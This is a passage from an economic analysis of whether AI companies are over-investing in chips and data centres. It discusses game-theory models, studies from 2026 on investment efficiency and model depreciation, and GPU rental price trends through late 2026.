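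Goswami, an analyst at the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, presents the same situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. He scores each outcome from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). In each cell, the first number is the company's score and the second is its competitor's.

| | Competitor invests heavily | Competitor does not |
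|---|---|---|
| Company invests heavily | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Company does not | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If the competitor invests, the company scores 2 by investing and 1 by holding back. If the competitor holds back, the company scores 4 by investing and 3 by holding back. Investing is better either way, so both invest and score 2, although both would score 3 if both held back. This explains how an executive can call the market overheated and still raise the budget.

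The conclusion depends on the scores, which Goswami assigned himself. He ranks overspending together above being left behind because he treats overspending as a financial loss and being left behind as a threat to the company's survival. That ranking is plausible for a hyperscaler with large profits from other businesses. For a neocloud that buys chips with borrowed money, a price war could mean bankruptcy, while staying small might be uncomfortable but safe. If those two scores were swapped, the best response to a competitor that invests heavily would be to hold back.

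Goswami acknowledges two other limits. A table with two fixed choices does not show how one company's lead can narrow the other's options, for example by taking scarce engineers and supplies. And if more computing brings smaller and smaller improvements in models, heavy investment loses some of its advantage. The game also happens only once, whereas real companies publish their spending every quarter and could reward one another's restraint. However, an explicit agreement to limit capacity would probably break competition law, and orders placed years in advance are hard for rivals to see.

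Cahn's escalation is also harder to derive than it seems. In the fixed-prize contest with four companies, suppose three of them raise their combined spending by $90 billion. The fourth company's best response is to cut its own spending by about $32 billion, because each dollar now adds less to its chance of winning. It would match its rivals only if it had another reason to, such as taking their spending as a sign that the prize is larger or believing that it could never close a large gap. Budgets that rise together are therefore weak evidence of an arms race, since good news about demand would also raise them all at once.

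### Chips that age quickly

Preemption requires a lasting commitment, and chips are poorly suited to provide one. In the earlier example, the established company has 40 units. If a new generation of chips cuts a rival's full cost per unit from 40 to 25, the rival enters with 20 units and earns 300 after its entry cost. The established company can then profitably run only 35 of its units, and its profit after paying for capacity is 25 instead of 800. Because Nvidia releases a new generation every year, capacity built to keep rivals out may not do so for long.

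Land, buildings and power connections keep their value much longer than chips, so a company trying to preempt its rivals would do better to secure these first and buy the chips later. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) argues that companies that already own many chips can also deter entrants by charging more than their running costs but too little to attract newcomers, while continuing to replace their chips. The paper cites Meta's computing business, Meta Compute, and leases of capacity at xAI's Colossus data centre as early signs of this strategy.

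The ageing of chips affects when companies spend in a contest more than how much they spend. If the $1,000 billion prize were really five yearly prizes of $200 billion, each going to the company with the best equipment that year, the four companies would spend $150 billion a year, which is the same $750 billion over five years. But faster ageing makes it more expensive to hold spare chips as insurance. If a chip lost its value in two years instead of four, keeping it idle would cost $20,000 a year, and the best number of chips in the earlier example would fall from about 1,200 to 1,076.

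The excess companies in Mankiw and Whinston's model do less lasting damage when equipment wears out quickly. A rental company that cannot earn back the price of new chips can stop replacing old ones, so surplus capacity shrinks within a few years unless lenders keep financing more.

### Capacity that companies can rent

An entrant that rents its computing is hard to deter because it avoids much of the cost of entry. Anthropic rents chips from Google and Amazon, and its models compete with Google's. Google is therefore not using its chips to shut out rival model developers, though it could still be trying to discourage other cloud providers.

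Long contracts can deter those providers without any extra capacity, as Aghion and Bolton showed in a 1987 model that *Entry Deterrence and Predation* also covers. A buyer values a product at $1, an established seller can supply it for 50 cents, and an entrant's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1. Without a contract, the entrant wins the buyer whenever its cost is below 50 cents, which is half the time. If the buyer signs a contract at 75 cents with a 50-cent penalty for leaving, the entrant must charge 25 cents or less, so it enters only a quarter of the time, even though the buyer is no worse off on average. Take-or-pay contracts have a similar effect, because a customer that must pay for its computing either way gains little from a cheaper offer.

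Renting can lower or raise the number of spare chips a company should own. If a company could always rent a missing chip for only $10,000 more than owning one would cost, idle and missing chips would be equally expensive and it would need no spares. If it could instead recover half the cost of an idle chip by renting it out, it should own about 1,320 chips rather than 1,200. A large cloud provider also needs a smaller reserve than its customers would need separately. Four companies with the demand described earlier would hold about 810 spare chips in total, but one provider serving all four would need about 405 if their demand varied independently.

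That saving disappears if all four want more computing at the same time. Developers' demand for computing probably rises and falls together, since one successful kind of product can lead every developer to seek more chips. Rental chips are then scarce when a company needs more, and rental prices are low when it has chips to spare.

In a contest, an active rental market encourages spending because losers can recover part of their outlay by renting out their capacity. If every contestant could later recover a quarter of its outlay, each would spend $250 billion instead of $187.5 billion and still lose $187.5 billion after the recovery. Renting also makes business stealing easier, since customers can move when their contracts end. But it makes prices easier to compare too, and if that pushes rents close to running costs, a newcomer gains little from each customer it takes.

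### Suppliers that set the pace

The preemption example assumes that both companies pay the same price for capacity. But buyers of AI equipment compete for limited supplies of packaging, memory and power, which makes deterrence cheaper. Suppose the established company buys early and its orders raise the price of capacity for everyone else from 30 to 35. It can then keep the rival out by building 35 units instead of 40, and it earns 875. Similarly, Cahn describes smaller companies' fear that Microsoft and Amazon will buy up the land, generators and cooling systems before they can.

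When chip supply is limited, a spending race may also add little capacity. If suppliers can deliver only 10 million chips and buyers raise their combined budgets from $500 billion to $750 billion, the average price rises from $50,000 to $75,000. The buyers may never earn the money back, but the number of chips stays the same. The extra $250 billion goes to Nvidia and its suppliers, so it lowers the buyers' profits but doesn't waste society's resources. Competition among buyers can therefore make capacity unprofitable even if none of it sits idle.

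Slow delivery increases the spare capacity companies need as insurance because they must order further ahead, when they know less about demand. If this doubled the standard deviation in the earlier example to 600 chips, the best number to own would rise from about 1,200 to 1,400. Companies may also order more than they want because they expect to receive only part of each order. A company that wants 1,200 chips and expects suppliers to deliver 70% of each order will ask for about 1,700. If production then catches up, the company may receive all 1,700.

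Business stealing, by contrast, explains little while customers are queueing. Existing providers already sell everything they have, so a newcomer serves customers who would otherwise wait, although its chips might have gone to another provider. Business stealing increases once supply catches up.

### What each explanation predicts

If companies build extra capacity to keep rivals out, they should build the most when a rival is undecided about entering, and stop the extra building once entry is certain or impossible. Established companies should also build before newcomers do, and concentrate on assets that last or are hard to obtain, such as sites with a power supply. The chemical industries did not show such a difference between established companies and newcomers.

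In a contest, companies spend according to the value of the prize. Their budgets should jump when a technical advance makes AI look more valuable, even if customer orders have not changed. A company that drops out should cut its spending sharply, and each remaining company should spend more because it has fewer opponents.

Business stealing is the only one of the four explanations that depends on where a newcomer's sales come from. If it is occurring, a new provider's chips should be busy and its accounts may look healthy, but total use should grow by much less than the newcomer sells, and existing providers should lose business or fill the freed capacity with less valuable work.

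A company that insures itself against shortages should hold spare capacity even if it has no competitor. The amount should grow with uncertainty about demand and shrink when forecasts improve or chips become easier to rent at short notice. If a shortage costs three times as much as idleness, the company should run short about one year in four and normally have idle chips in the others. A company that runs short every year either could not buy the reserve it wanted or does not consider shortages so expensive.

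## How much over-investment do economic models find?

Entry deterrence, contests and business stealing explain why AI companies might build too much, but not by how much. Three studies from 2026 fit economic models to data on AI investment. One estimates that investment is 1.5 to 3 times the efficient amount, another calculates how much productivity must have risen for the spending to pay off, and the third finds too little investment in new AI models.

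### A race for a few dominant positions

*The AI investment race*, a July 2026 working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), models the AI boom as a contest in which a few winners take most of the revenue. As in Tullock's contest, each company ignores the harm its spending does to its rivals, so together the companies invest more than the technology's benefits to society justify. In the model, companies can also borrow and own stakes in one another, as real AI companies do.

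The model's parameters come from company accounts and disclosed deals. Under a conservative baseline, companies invest about 50% more than the efficient amount. If demand is less elastic, meaning that customers increase their use less when the price falls, they invest about three times the efficient amount. Applied to the $755 billion forecast for the five largest buyers in 2026, these ratios would mean that $250 billion to $500 billion is excessive. This is a rough guide because not all of that spending is for AI.

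Elasticity determines how much of a company's new revenue is also new to the industry. Extra capacity mostly serves new uses if customers respond strongly to lower prices, but if they respond weakly, it mainly pushes the price down, and a company gains revenue largely at its rivals' expense.

Chung's contest model, in which the prize grows with spending, shows the same pattern. In his example, four companies spend about $766 billion, roughly 3.1 times the $250 billion that would maximise their combined profit. If the prize is what customers pay for computing, the example implies an elasticity of 2, meaning that use grows by about 2% when the price falls by 1%. The ratio falls to 2.4 with an elasticity of 4 and rises to 4.8 with one of 1.33.

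Demand is therefore the weakest part of the BIS estimate, which doubles when the assumed elasticity changes. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), an accounting study of AI investment, explains that detailed data on demand for AI services are too scarce to settle whether the industry is overinvesting. The estimate also depends on the assumption that only a few cloud providers will win. If many could each earn a normal return, they would have less reason to race to invest.

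### How a larger boom leads to a deeper bust

Companies that borrowed to build may have to sell chips when revenue is lower than expected. AI chips have few other uses, so the natural buyers are other AI companies, which are short of money at the same time. In 1992, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described this problem for specialised assets in general.

Suppose a company owns 1,000 chips worth $40,000 each and owes $28 million, and its loan agreement limits the debt to 80% of the chips' market value. If the price falls to $32,000, the company has to sell 375 chips to repay part of the loan. If its sales and those of other borrowers push the price down to $30,000, it has to sell another 167. A company that owed only $20 million would not have to sell any. In the BIS model, losses from fire sales likewise grow with debt.

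A larger boom also leaves more surplus chips to sell. If customers turn out to need 10 million chips, building 15 million leaves a surplus of 5 million, and building 30 million leaves a surplus of 20 million. The few buyers with money to spend will pay much less for each chip when the surplus is four times as large.

The race to build early also makes a bust more likely. A company that builds $10 billion of capacity now and plans another $10 billion for next year can cancel the second investment if demand is weak. If it borrows to build all $20 billion now to get a head start, it spends the money before learning what customers will pay. In the model, only a strong rise in the technology's productivity can sustain the boom.

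One company's failure can spread through stakes, loans and purchase commitments. Suppose an AI developer fails owing $12 billion to cloud companies that each have $8 billion of capital to absorb losses. If three cloud companies share the loss equally, each loses $4 billion and survives. If one company bears the whole loss, it fails too, and its lenders lose the remaining $4 billion. This fits the finding in *The AI investment race* that failures spread more easily in a concentrated network.

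Spreading the exposure doesn't help against a very large loss. If the developer owed $30 billion, splitting that debt equally among the three cloud companies would bring them all down. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi found a similar reversal in financial networks in 2015. The BIS calculation also relies on disclosed deals, and the bank has warned that companies usually disclose the terms poorly (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*).

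The BIS has become more worried during 2026. In January, its bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) described the risks to financial stability as moderate, but expected companies to rely more on debt. By June, its annual report described spending that was growing faster than the largest companies' earnings, with some of them borrowing to cover the difference. Lichtenberg reports that the BIS did not go as far as calling the boom a bubble, but compared it with the canal, railway and dotcom booms, which all ended in recessions.

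### What the spending says about companies' expectations

Wachter and Wachter ask what companies must believe about AI for their spending to make sense, but do not calculate an efficient level of investment. In their model, a company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar spent earns just enough to cover its cost. They assume that AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year and that investors require a 15% return, so the last dollar has to earn 40 cents a year.

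If a technical advance makes all the equipment more productive, the last dollar earns more than 40 cents, so companies buy more equipment. Each addition earns a little less than the one before, and in this model the return falls back to 40 cents once the stock of equipment has grown by the same factor as productivity. The growth in equipment therefore indicates how large an advance the companies believe has taken place.

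The five largest buyers spent about $155 billion in 2022 and a similar amount in 2023. Wachter and Wachter treat this as the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, which implies a stock of $620 billion if 25% wears out each year. Actual and forecast spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, roughly what the companies would need to raise the stock to $1,670 billion and replace what wears out along the way. The stock would then be 2.7 times as large, and the investment would lose money unless productivity had also risen to about 2.7 times its earlier level.

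The required return cancels out of this calculation because it applies both before and after the advance. The starting point matters more. If half of the 2022 spending was unrelated to AI and continued at the same level, the result would be about 4.4 instead of 2.7. If the equipment lasted six years instead of four, the result would fall to 2.3. If 2027 spending only matched the 2026 forecast, the result would still be 2.4, so it doesn't depend on another large increase next year.

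According to the model, a boom of this size would eventually raise US economic output by about 5.4% and the AI sector's share of output from 3.1% to 8%. Daron Acemoglu, who estimated the gains task by task, expects AI to raise productivity across the economy by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. If he is right, the companies expect far too much from AI or have some other reason to spend.

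### Why the 2.7 figure is not a verdict

Wachter and Wachter assume that the companies, taken together, are not destroying value, which is the weakest part of their argument as a test for overcapacity. The 2.7 figure describes what managers appear to believe. If productivity had not risen at all, the last dollar of equipment would earn about 21 cents a year, less than the 25 cents lost to depreciation. If productivity had only doubled, the last dollar would earn about 33 cents, a return of 8% after depreciation instead of 15%. The chips could be busy in both cases, but the capacity would be unprofitable.

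Managers might spend more than the technology justifies for two reasons. They may all be too optimistic, as telecommunications managers were when their companies laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Or each company may invest as if it will win a large share of the market, although they cannot all win one. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 how such races lead companies to spend too much on research.

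To examine the race, the paper repeats the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor and built only for its own use. The implied rise in productivity is 2.0 times for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. Every company would therefore have to expect a large rise in productivity, even if it ignored its rivals. But Oracle spent only $5 billion in 2022, and its high figure could also mean that it expects to take customers from the others.

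Companies may also spend to keep the business they have. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), which evaluates whether AI is in a financial bubble, describes the hyperscalers' spending as partly defensive and warns that it can still destroy value if the new capacity earns low returns. If spending is defensive, a rise in it would be weak evidence about productivity. However, a company with market power invests less than a competitive one would after the same advance, and a cautious manager may invest less than is profitable. In either case, the true advance would be larger than 2.7.

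In Wachter and Wachter's model, companies can also end up with surplus equipment without having made a mistake. The model assumes a 50% chance of another equally large advance in 2029 and again in 2030. Companies have to order equipment before they know the outcome, so in 2028 they raise the stock they want from $1,670 billion to $2,970 billion. If neither advance arrives, which has a one in four chance, they would need only $1,760 billion of equipment, and about 40% of the stock would be surplus. The surplus would be smaller in a version of the model where companies adjust more slowly, closing a third of the gap between the stock they have and the stock they want each year.

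In that case spending would fall from the $1,090 billion forecast for 2027 to about $440 billion a year, even though the first advance was real. Much of today's spending in the model is a one-time expansion, and maintaining equipment costs far less than building up the stock. A collapse in chip orders would therefore be weak evidence that the earlier investment was excessive.

### Why developers might invest too little in models

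Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) studied a different asset, the trained model, in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They collected weekly data on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between AI models by changing one line of code. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 companies between February 2024 and October 2026. Each version is a fixed set of weights, so its quality does not change after release.

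A leading version lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its initial rise and about 96% in a year. Newer versions from rivals took about four-fifths of the lost share, and newer versions from the same company took between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely the company's versions compete with one another. The half-life of a version's share was nine weeks in programming and seven months in role-play, while in translation the share did not decline.

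This turnover makes it hard for a company to earn back the cost of a version. In a market that isn't growing, a version that brings in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year about a month after release would earn about $400 million over its life, in today's money. If the market grew as fast as OpenRouter's, it would earn $1.2 billion. Zhang and colleagues estimate that at least three-quarters of what companies spend on versions replaces capability that competitors have made obsolete.

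An old version of a model still answers questions as well as it did at release, so its falling revenue doesn't necessarily mean the investment was wasted. It loses revenue because customers have found something better or cheaper. The price of using a model of a given quality fell by about 70% a year over the period, mostly because new models entered the market rather than because companies cut their prices. Customers keep much of that benefit, and a company that considers only its own revenue leaves it out.

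Zhang and colleagues therefore compare rivals' losses from a new version with customers' gains beyond the price they pay. They find that the losses are about three-quarters of the gains, so rivals and customers together benefit and companies invest too little. The calculation assumes logit demand, a standard model in which customers choose among products by quality, price and personal taste. It also assumes static pricing, in which each company sets the price that maximises its current profit, and it leaves out how rivals' investment might respond.

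A simplified version of the calculation shows where the result comes from. Suppose 1,000 customers choose among four models, each from a different company. Each model has 20% of the customers, and the remaining 20% use something else. Each company earns $25 per customer. One company improves its model by an amount worth $1 to each customer and keeps its price the same.

Its 200 existing customers gain $200 in total. With logit demand and these margins, about eight new customers arrive, six from the other three companies and two from outside. The company earns another $200 and its rivals lose $150, so the total gain to customers and companies is $250. If the improvement costs $220, the company won't make it, even though the total gain exceeds the cost.

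Whether the company invests too little depends on the share of customers who start outside the market. If all 1,000 customers already used one of the four models, rivals' loss would exactly equal customers' gain, and the company would invest the right amount. In this simplified model, rivals' loss can never exceed customers' gain when the companies are the same size. The finding of too little investment therefore comes more from the assumptions than from the data, which mainly determine the size of the shortfall.

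Logit demand is the weakest of these assumptions because it gives every new product some value of its own. In the example, if a fifth company released an exact copy of an existing model at the same price, the formula would count a gain of $3.65 for every customer, though none had gained anything new. Zhang and colleagues tested how customers switch and found that a new version takes customers from its rivals roughly in proportion to their size, as the logit model predicts. That supports the estimates of who loses revenue, but not the value the model places on having more options.

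The marketplace data also exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use a developer's own app. Some of these customers cannot switch easily, so they may benefit less from a rival's better model.

These results do not show that companies should buy more chips. The same chip can run an old model and its replacement, so models can lose their value quickly while the chips remain useful. More work on models would require more computing for research and training, but the study does not estimate how much, or how many chips customers need for inference. Companies could be investing too little in models while building too many data centres.

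### Why the estimates disagree

The studies differ in what they count as a gain, as well as in the assets they examine.

| Study | Investment it covers | What counts as a gain | Does the prize grow? | Are users' gains beyond the price included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI investment race* | AI companies' investment | The technology's return to society, less the cost | Depends on how demand responds to price, and a few companies win most of it | Not in the related sector surplus in the BIS annual report |
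| Wachter and Wachter | Capital expenditure of five companies | Return on equipment, and added economic output | Yes, with productivity | Not separately |
| Zhang and colleagues | New versions of models | Companies' profits and users' gains | Yes, when customers come from outside the market | Yes |

Whether a model finds over-investment can depend on how it treats users' gains. According to Lichtenberg, the annual report defines the sector's surplus as total payoffs minus investment costs, and finds that this surplus shrinks as competition raises spending and could turn negative. That measure is useful to shareholders and lenders, but it leaves out whatever users gain beyond what they pay.

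In Chung's example, companies spend $766 billion, about three times the $250 billion that would maximize their combined profit. If users' gains count too, the best level is $1,000 billion, at which customers pay exactly what the last unit of computing costs. By that standard, the companies spend 23% too little. This shortfall is between 23% and 24% whether the elasticity is 1.33 or 4.

This reversal happens only if each dollar adds computing that customers use. If companies spend to outbid one another for scarce chips, or to train models that users find interchangeable, customers gain little and the spending looks more like Tullock's contest for a fixed prize. The BIS model also includes debt, fire sales and failures that spread, while Zhang and colleagues leave financing out. A project can be worth building for its users and still bankrupt its owner, which can harm companies that had no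 part in the decision to build it.

For data centres, the BIS estimate is the most relevant because it is the only one that compares AI investment with an efficient level. It supports the claim that competition pushes companies to invest more than is good for their combined profits. The claim that society would be better off with a third or two-thirds less investment is weaker, because it depends on how much users gain and on an elasticity that nobody has measured well.

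### Shrinking demand, repeated busts and catastrophic risk

Some other 2026 models change the assumptions about demand. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, considers what happens if AI replaces so many workers that consumers have less to spend. As income moves from workers to AI owners, who invest more of it, the market for AI's output may shrink. Companies that foresee this may decide that automating another task is not worth the cost.

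The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) includes a simulation based on this work. In it, economic growth first rises, then falls below its historical rate of 2% a year because displaced workers spend less. Data centres built on the assumption that demand will keep growing would then face weak demand in the long run, even if AI worked as well as their owners had hoped. The BIS treats this as one of four scenarios, and the outcome depends on how much AI profits rely on consumer spending.

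*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work, and includes the risk of catastrophe. In the model, companies above a critical market size race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. The model does not concern chip capacity, but it shows that counting people outside the market does not always strengthen the case for more investment, because those people may benefit from better AI or suffer if it goes badly wrong.

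A market can also go through repeated busts even as demand rises in the long run. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) models how a new technology spreads through a network of users. In its stable case, the market settles at a steady size. In its chaotic case, the market keeps growing, but each recovery in demand sets off a race to supply it, and the booms and busts generally become larger. The model assumes that hype and reputation drive demand more than stable needs do, which may fit companies trying AI for the first time better than customers with long-term computing contracts.

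## Is the capacity being used?

Rents are the quickest evidence of whether customers want all the chips that companies are buying. If many chips were idle, owners competing for tenants would push rents down towards running costs, which were about 34 cents an hour in the earlier example. In early December 2026, a B200, the standard chip in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, rented for $6.62 to $8.92 an hour, depending on the index. At those prices, few chips that are ready to use can be without a tenant. Rents are weaker evidence about chips still in warehouses and rented chips that tenants barely use.

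### How the indexes are built

No central exchange records every chip rental, so each index publisher has to collect prices itself. Ornn, a market data company, uses completed deals. Silicon Data gathers prices from many rental platforms and adjusts them for differences between the machines. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in April, launched an index of one-year H100 contract prices. Platts, the part of S&P Global that publishes benchmark oil prices, traditionally has reporters collect bids, offers and deals, then use them to judge what a standard trade would cost.

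These methods give different results for the same chip, partly because sellers advertise higher prices than they accept. In mid-October, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of transactions, but the median advertised price was 29% higher, at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That median came from 36 listings by 34 providers, so a small provider could count as much as a large one.

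A rental price index can also rise because tenants shift towards shorter contracts, even if no price has changed. An owner will usually accept less per hour from a tenant who commits for a year, especially if the owner expects rents to fall. Suppose short rentals cost $10 an hour and one-year contracts cost $6. If short rentals grow from 30% to 60% of the deals in the index, its average rises from $7.20 to $8.40.

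The gap between the lowest and highest B200 rental prices is large enough to change a company's results. A thousand chips rented around the clock bring in $58 million a year at $6.62 an hour and $78 million at $8.92. It is therefore safer to follow one index over time than to compare a price from one index with a later price from another.

### The rise and partial fall of rents

Chip rents fell during 2025. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a Financial Times report that the rent of one Nvidia chip dropped from about $3.20 an hour early in the year to $2.80. Smaller providers led the cuts, while Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle hardly changed their prices.

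The rental market for AI chips tightened early in 2026. By 13 April, renting a Blackwell chip cost $4.08 an hour, 48% more than 60 days earlier (Tunguz, 2026, *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*). That month, half of the providers SemiAnalysis asked had no H100s or H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) left, and customers had already reserved all the capacity due to open before August or September. Ornn's price for the B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in the three months to early December (Chinese financial site 中财网, 2026, *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期*). One price series shows the H200 up about 160% between January and October.

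The first and last B200 prices below come from Ornn. The others may come from different indexes, so the table shows only roughly how the price changed over time.

| Date in 2026 | Chip | Rent per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | Blackwell | about $2.76, implied by the later rise | Tunguz |
| 13 April | Blackwell | $4.08 | Tunguz |
| Early September | B200 | $6.38 | 中财网 |
| 28 November | B200 | $9.52 | EconoTimes |
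| Early December | B200 | $8.92 | 中财网 |

Rental prices fell first for the B300, a later Blackwell chip with more memory. By 24 November, Ornn's B300 price was about 24% below its mid-October peak, while its H200 price had fallen 16% and its B200 price 8.8% since early November. These figures come from the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), which also lists the H200 at $6.53 an hour on 24 November. That implies a peak of about $7.80.

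GPU rental prices had been falling together, but they diverged in the week to 28 November. The B200 rose 4.7%, the H200 rose 14.7% to $6.88 and the H100 rose 2.1% to $2.95, while the B300 fell another 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A price that rises 160% and then falls 16% is still more than twice its starting level, so the H200 probably still cost far more than in January. Blackwell chips cost about three times as much in early December as in mid-February.

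The H200's price is also a reason to be cautious about these numbers. The H200 uses the same processor as the H100 and has about 1.8 times as much memory, yet in late November it rented for 2.3 times the H100's price. Extra memory can be worth more than its size suggests if it lets a model fit on fewer chips. But the H200 price may also be based on only a few deals, which would explain why it jumped almost 15% in one week.

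### Signs of surplus in November

The clearest price cut came from SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips from data centres in and around Memphis. In November it lowered its asking price for small groups of Blackwell chips from between $15 and $15.50 an hour to between $10 and $12, a cut of 20% to 35%. Parekh, citing a SemiAnalysis report to clients, notes that large tenants such as Anthropic and Google already paid about as much. Small tenants had been paying extra because they had no alternative. The new price is close to what the B200 and B300 cost elsewhere, so SpaceX gave up a premium but did not undercut the market.

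SpaceX's older chips are a stronger sign of surplus. Anthropic reportedly will not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX is offering them to new customers from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price on 24 November. Some of that discount may reflect the size of the block and the later start date, but SpaceX would have little reason to offer it if it expected rental prices to hold.

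Anthropic agreed in May to use more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus 1, one of SpaceX's data centres. If the returned chips are among them, Anthropic is giving up almost a quarter of the total. According to Anthropic's prospectus, as summarised by 自由時報, the fixed terms of some of its contracts with SpaceX end in January and March 2027, after which either company can leave with 90 days' notice. Neither company has confirmed the return, and Anthropic's reason is unknown. It may have wanted newer chips that produce more tokens for the same power. That would mean weak demand for old chips, but not necessarily for computing.

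Server sellers also had unsold stock. On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" that had built up within weeks. Three days later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported, citing brokers who arrange such deals, that some AI startups were quietly trying to sublet servers. One of these startups earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business, according to *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account of the brokers' remarks. The startups had signed long contracts to secure chips, and some of the chips stood idle between training runs.

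Subletting alone doesn't show whether chips are scarce or in surplus. In April, when chips were hard to find, SemiAnalysis had already heard of tenants renting out parts of their clusters. Tenants who sublet for more than they pay are profiting from a shortage, while those who accept less have too many chips. Faisal adds that rents on multi-year contracts are falling, which fits a surplus better. However, brokers see only part of the market, and they gain from drawing attention to resales.

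### Why rents were so high

Strong demand is the simplest explanation for the rise in rents. JPMorgan expected shipments of new AI chips to grow 61% in 2026, and more supply lowers rents if nothing else changes. Since rents rose, demand must have grown faster than the supply of chips that tenants could use. SemiAnalysis attributed the tight market in April to a surge in inference and to open-weight models, which anyone with a rented chip can run. Rents also rose for the H200, a previous-generation chip, as one would expect if tenants wanted any working chip and not just the newest.

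But tenants may not be able to use every chip that has shipped, since each needs a building, cooling and a power connection. Suppose customers want a million chips and suppliers deliver a million, but data centres can power only 700,000. Tenants will bid up the rent of the 700,000, and the other 300,000 will pile up in warehouses. A shortage of power and buildings would therefore cause high rents and unsold servers at the same time, and both were present in November. Strong demand alone would not leave servers unsold.

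The two explanations are compatible, because power would not be scarce if few people wanted to run chips. But they have different implications for future rents. If sites are the bottleneck, owners will start competing to rent out the stored chips once enough power arrives, and rents could fall quickly even if demand keeps growing.

Tenants pay much higher rents for computing now than for computing over several years, so they do seem to expect rents to fall. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects contract prices per megawatt of data centre capacity. The table converts them into rents, assuming that each chip needs two kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment. IREN and Nscale build data centres and rent out AI chips.

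| Length of commitment | Contract | Million dollars per megawatt per year | Approximate rent per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | CoreWeave's short contracts | 40 | $9.10 |
| 90 days' notice after a first period | SpaceX with Anthropic and Google, HSBC estimate | 22–50 | $5.00–11.40 |
| Three years | IREN's recent contracts | more than 20 | more than $4.60 |
| Five years | Nvidia renting from IREN | 18.2–18.7 | $4.20–4.30 |
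| Five years | Nscale's average | 13.45 | $3.10 |
| Five years | Microsoft renting from IREN | 9.7 | $2.20 |

If rents started at $9.10 and fell 40% a year, they would average about $4.20 over five years, the same as the rate in Nvidia's contract. This is only a rough estimate of what the market expects, because owners also accept lower rents in exchange for five years of certain income, and Microsoft signed its contract with IREN in November 2025, when rents were far lower. Still, a tenant who expected rents to stay around $9 would gladly pay more than $4 for a five-year contract.

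Tighter credit might raise rents because companies that cannot borrow cheaply rent chips instead of buying them. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays 7% on almost all of its existing debt, but that buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15% to 16%. For a $40,000 chip paid off in equal instalments over four years, raising the rate from 7% to 15.5% adds about 27 cents an hour to the cost. Ornn's B200 price rose by $2.54 in three months, so the extra interest would account for roughly a tenth of the increase.

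Tight credit may have moved some demand from buying chips to renting them, but it probably did not start the rise in rents. It could matter more by reducing the number of buyers, since a startup that cannot get a loan has to rent, and a neocloud that cannot borrow adds no chips to the rental supply. But if many buyers were giving up, Nvidia's sales would suffer, and they were still growing quickly in the quarter to October. Rents had also started to climb by February, months before bond buyers demanded 15%.

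Concentration among sellers explains the least of the rise in rents. Nvidia's prices raise the cost of every rented chip, but its gross margin stayed near 75% while rents roughly tripled, so most of the increase went to the companies that own the chips. There are many of these companies, and the October sample of H100 prices alone included 34 providers. Fewer sellers offer large blocks of connected chips, which may be why SpaceX could charge small tenants $15. Owners would have to leave chips idle to keep rents high by agreement or habit, but the providers were sold out in April.

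### Why rents then fell

The pattern of the fall in rental prices fits new supply better than a collapse in demand. Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips are already shipping, and many more should arrive in 2027. Tenants expecting them will hesitate to sign for Blackwell at peak prices, and the most exposed owners should cut first. According to SemiAnalysis, SpaceX cut prices early because most of its leases are short and it wants its chips rented before the new ones reach the market. The B300's price fell first and furthest, perhaps because it had included the largest scarcity premium, which EconoTimes suggests was reduced by expectations of better supply.

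A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. If they have to leave, the data centres there will need other customers, and servers on their way to the region will need other buyers. According to EconoTimes, Nvidia has asked its manufacturing partners to hold shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Some of the unsold servers of late November may have been meant for the region.

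The rule cannot explain the start of the fall, because prices peaked in mid-October for the B300 and in early November for the other chips. Providers may have anticipated it, but the weekly price gains for three of the four chips just after it took effect suggest a modest impact. 中财网 describes the change as a single small drop in on-demand prices, after which the wider market was stable. That could understate the effect, since contracts with Chinese customers may take months to wind down.

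Weaker demand is harder to rule out. Some firms that track token use have seen its growth slow, and the startups offering spare servers clearly ordered more than they need. But slower growth can create a surplus even while use is still rising. If demand for computing had been growing 60% a year and then grew only 40%, suppliers who had ordered chips for 60% growth would have a surplus of about 14%.

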